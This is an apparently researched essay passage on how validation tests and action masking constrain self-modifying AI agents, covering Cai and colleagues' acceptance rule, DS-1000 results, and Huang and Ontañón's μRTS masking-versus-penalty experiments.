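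An agent can recover from a destructive change only if something outside the new version survives and detects the failure in time. A 50-step test would miss the failure in Tětek and colleagues' chain of programs, which behaves perfectly for 66 steps.

Valid modifications still have to pass a statistical test. The rule that Cai and colleagues propose limits the average change, up or down, on tasks the current agent already does well. It also requires the modified agent to improve on tasks the current agent fails, by enough to outweigh the worst losses this limit allows plus any measurement error.

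The rule eventually rejects every change, including good ones. Suppose each task either succeeds or fails, and the rule allows an average change of 0.05 on tasks that used to succeed. Once the agent fails no more than 1 task in 21, fixing every failure wouldn't outweigh the losses the rule assumes, so the agent can't approve any change, even with perfect measurements. Cai and colleagues offer a less strict rule that measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst. It can approve some changes beyond that point, but as the room for improvement shrinks, the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in inverse proportion.

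They also tried their approach on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Of 288 attempts to modify an agent, only 2 passed validation. Repeated runs on other problems suggested that between 26 and 38 percent of attempts, depending on how the system generated them, had met the target. Those estimates are very uncertain (the highest has an interval from 14 to 65 percent), and a modification could meet the target and still make the agent worse overall. But further tests confirmed that at least one rejected modification was an improvement. Its estimated gain on tasks that the old agent had failed was 0.146, but the test rejected it because the lower end of the margin of error was 0.038, below the required 0.05. With 48 validation tasks in each setting, the system didn't have enough evidence to recognise most of the possible good changes.

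### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

None of these systems compares excluding an option with penalizing it. The closest experiment is older and concerns ordinary actions in a game. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020), Shengyi Huang and Santiago Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game. At each step the agent chooses a square on the map and an order for whatever is there. Most combinations are invalid, for example because the square is empty, and the proportion of invalid combinations is higher on larger maps.

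Huang and Ontañón trained all the agents with the same learning algorithm, PPO, on maps from 4 × 4 to 24 × 24 squares. Some agents used a mask, which makes the probability of choosing an invalid action practically zero. Others could choose invalid actions, with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point each time.

The masked agents solved the task on every map by reaching a score of 40. They needed about 9 percent of the training time on the smallest map and about 18 percent on the largest. Agents with a penalty of 0.01 also solved the smallest map, but on maps of 10 × 10 squares and above, penalised agents scored close to zero whatever the penalty. They had to learn by trial which actions were invalid, which left them little chance of finding the resources on a large map.

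The mask replaces the score of each invalid action with a very large negative number, such as −100 million, before the agent's network calculates probabilities from the scores. In the code, exclusion is therefore a huge penalty, but the penalty applies to the choice of action, not to the rewards from which the agent learns.

Later work extended masks to actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a motor. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), by Roland Stolz, Hanna Krasowski and colleagues, calculates the permitted actions from a model of how the system moves. On four control tasks, masked agents learned faster and ended with higher rewards than agents without a mask. Ren and colleagues' newer comparison of agents with and without checks concerns self-modification itself, but it doesn't include a version that lets broken agents through and penalises them.

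Huang and Ontañón's result is good evidence that exclusion makes learning easier when there is a reliable list of bad actions. In μRTS the rules determine that list at every step, so the mask is always correct. Rice's theorem rules out such a list for self-modifications in general. Actions in the game are also either valid or invalid, whereas Upgrade is a good change with a small chance of being fatal.

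The invalid actions were also harmless. An agent that gave an order to an empty square wasted a turn and tried again, so it could learn from thousands of mistakes. An agent that deletes itself can't try again, so a penalty can influence it only if it predicts the deletion. The experiment measures how fast agents learn from penalties they have received. It therefore doesn't show how an agent would respond to a penalty it has only predicted, which is what a designer worried about Wipe needs to know.

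Huang and Ontañón also switched the mask off after training. The agents still gathered resources, but less well, particularly on larger maps, because they sometimes chose invalid actions that the mask had always blocked. An agent trained with a checker that blocks self-destructive changes could have the same weakness. If the checker misses a fatal change, the agent may have no reason to refuse it unless the designer also penalizes destruction.
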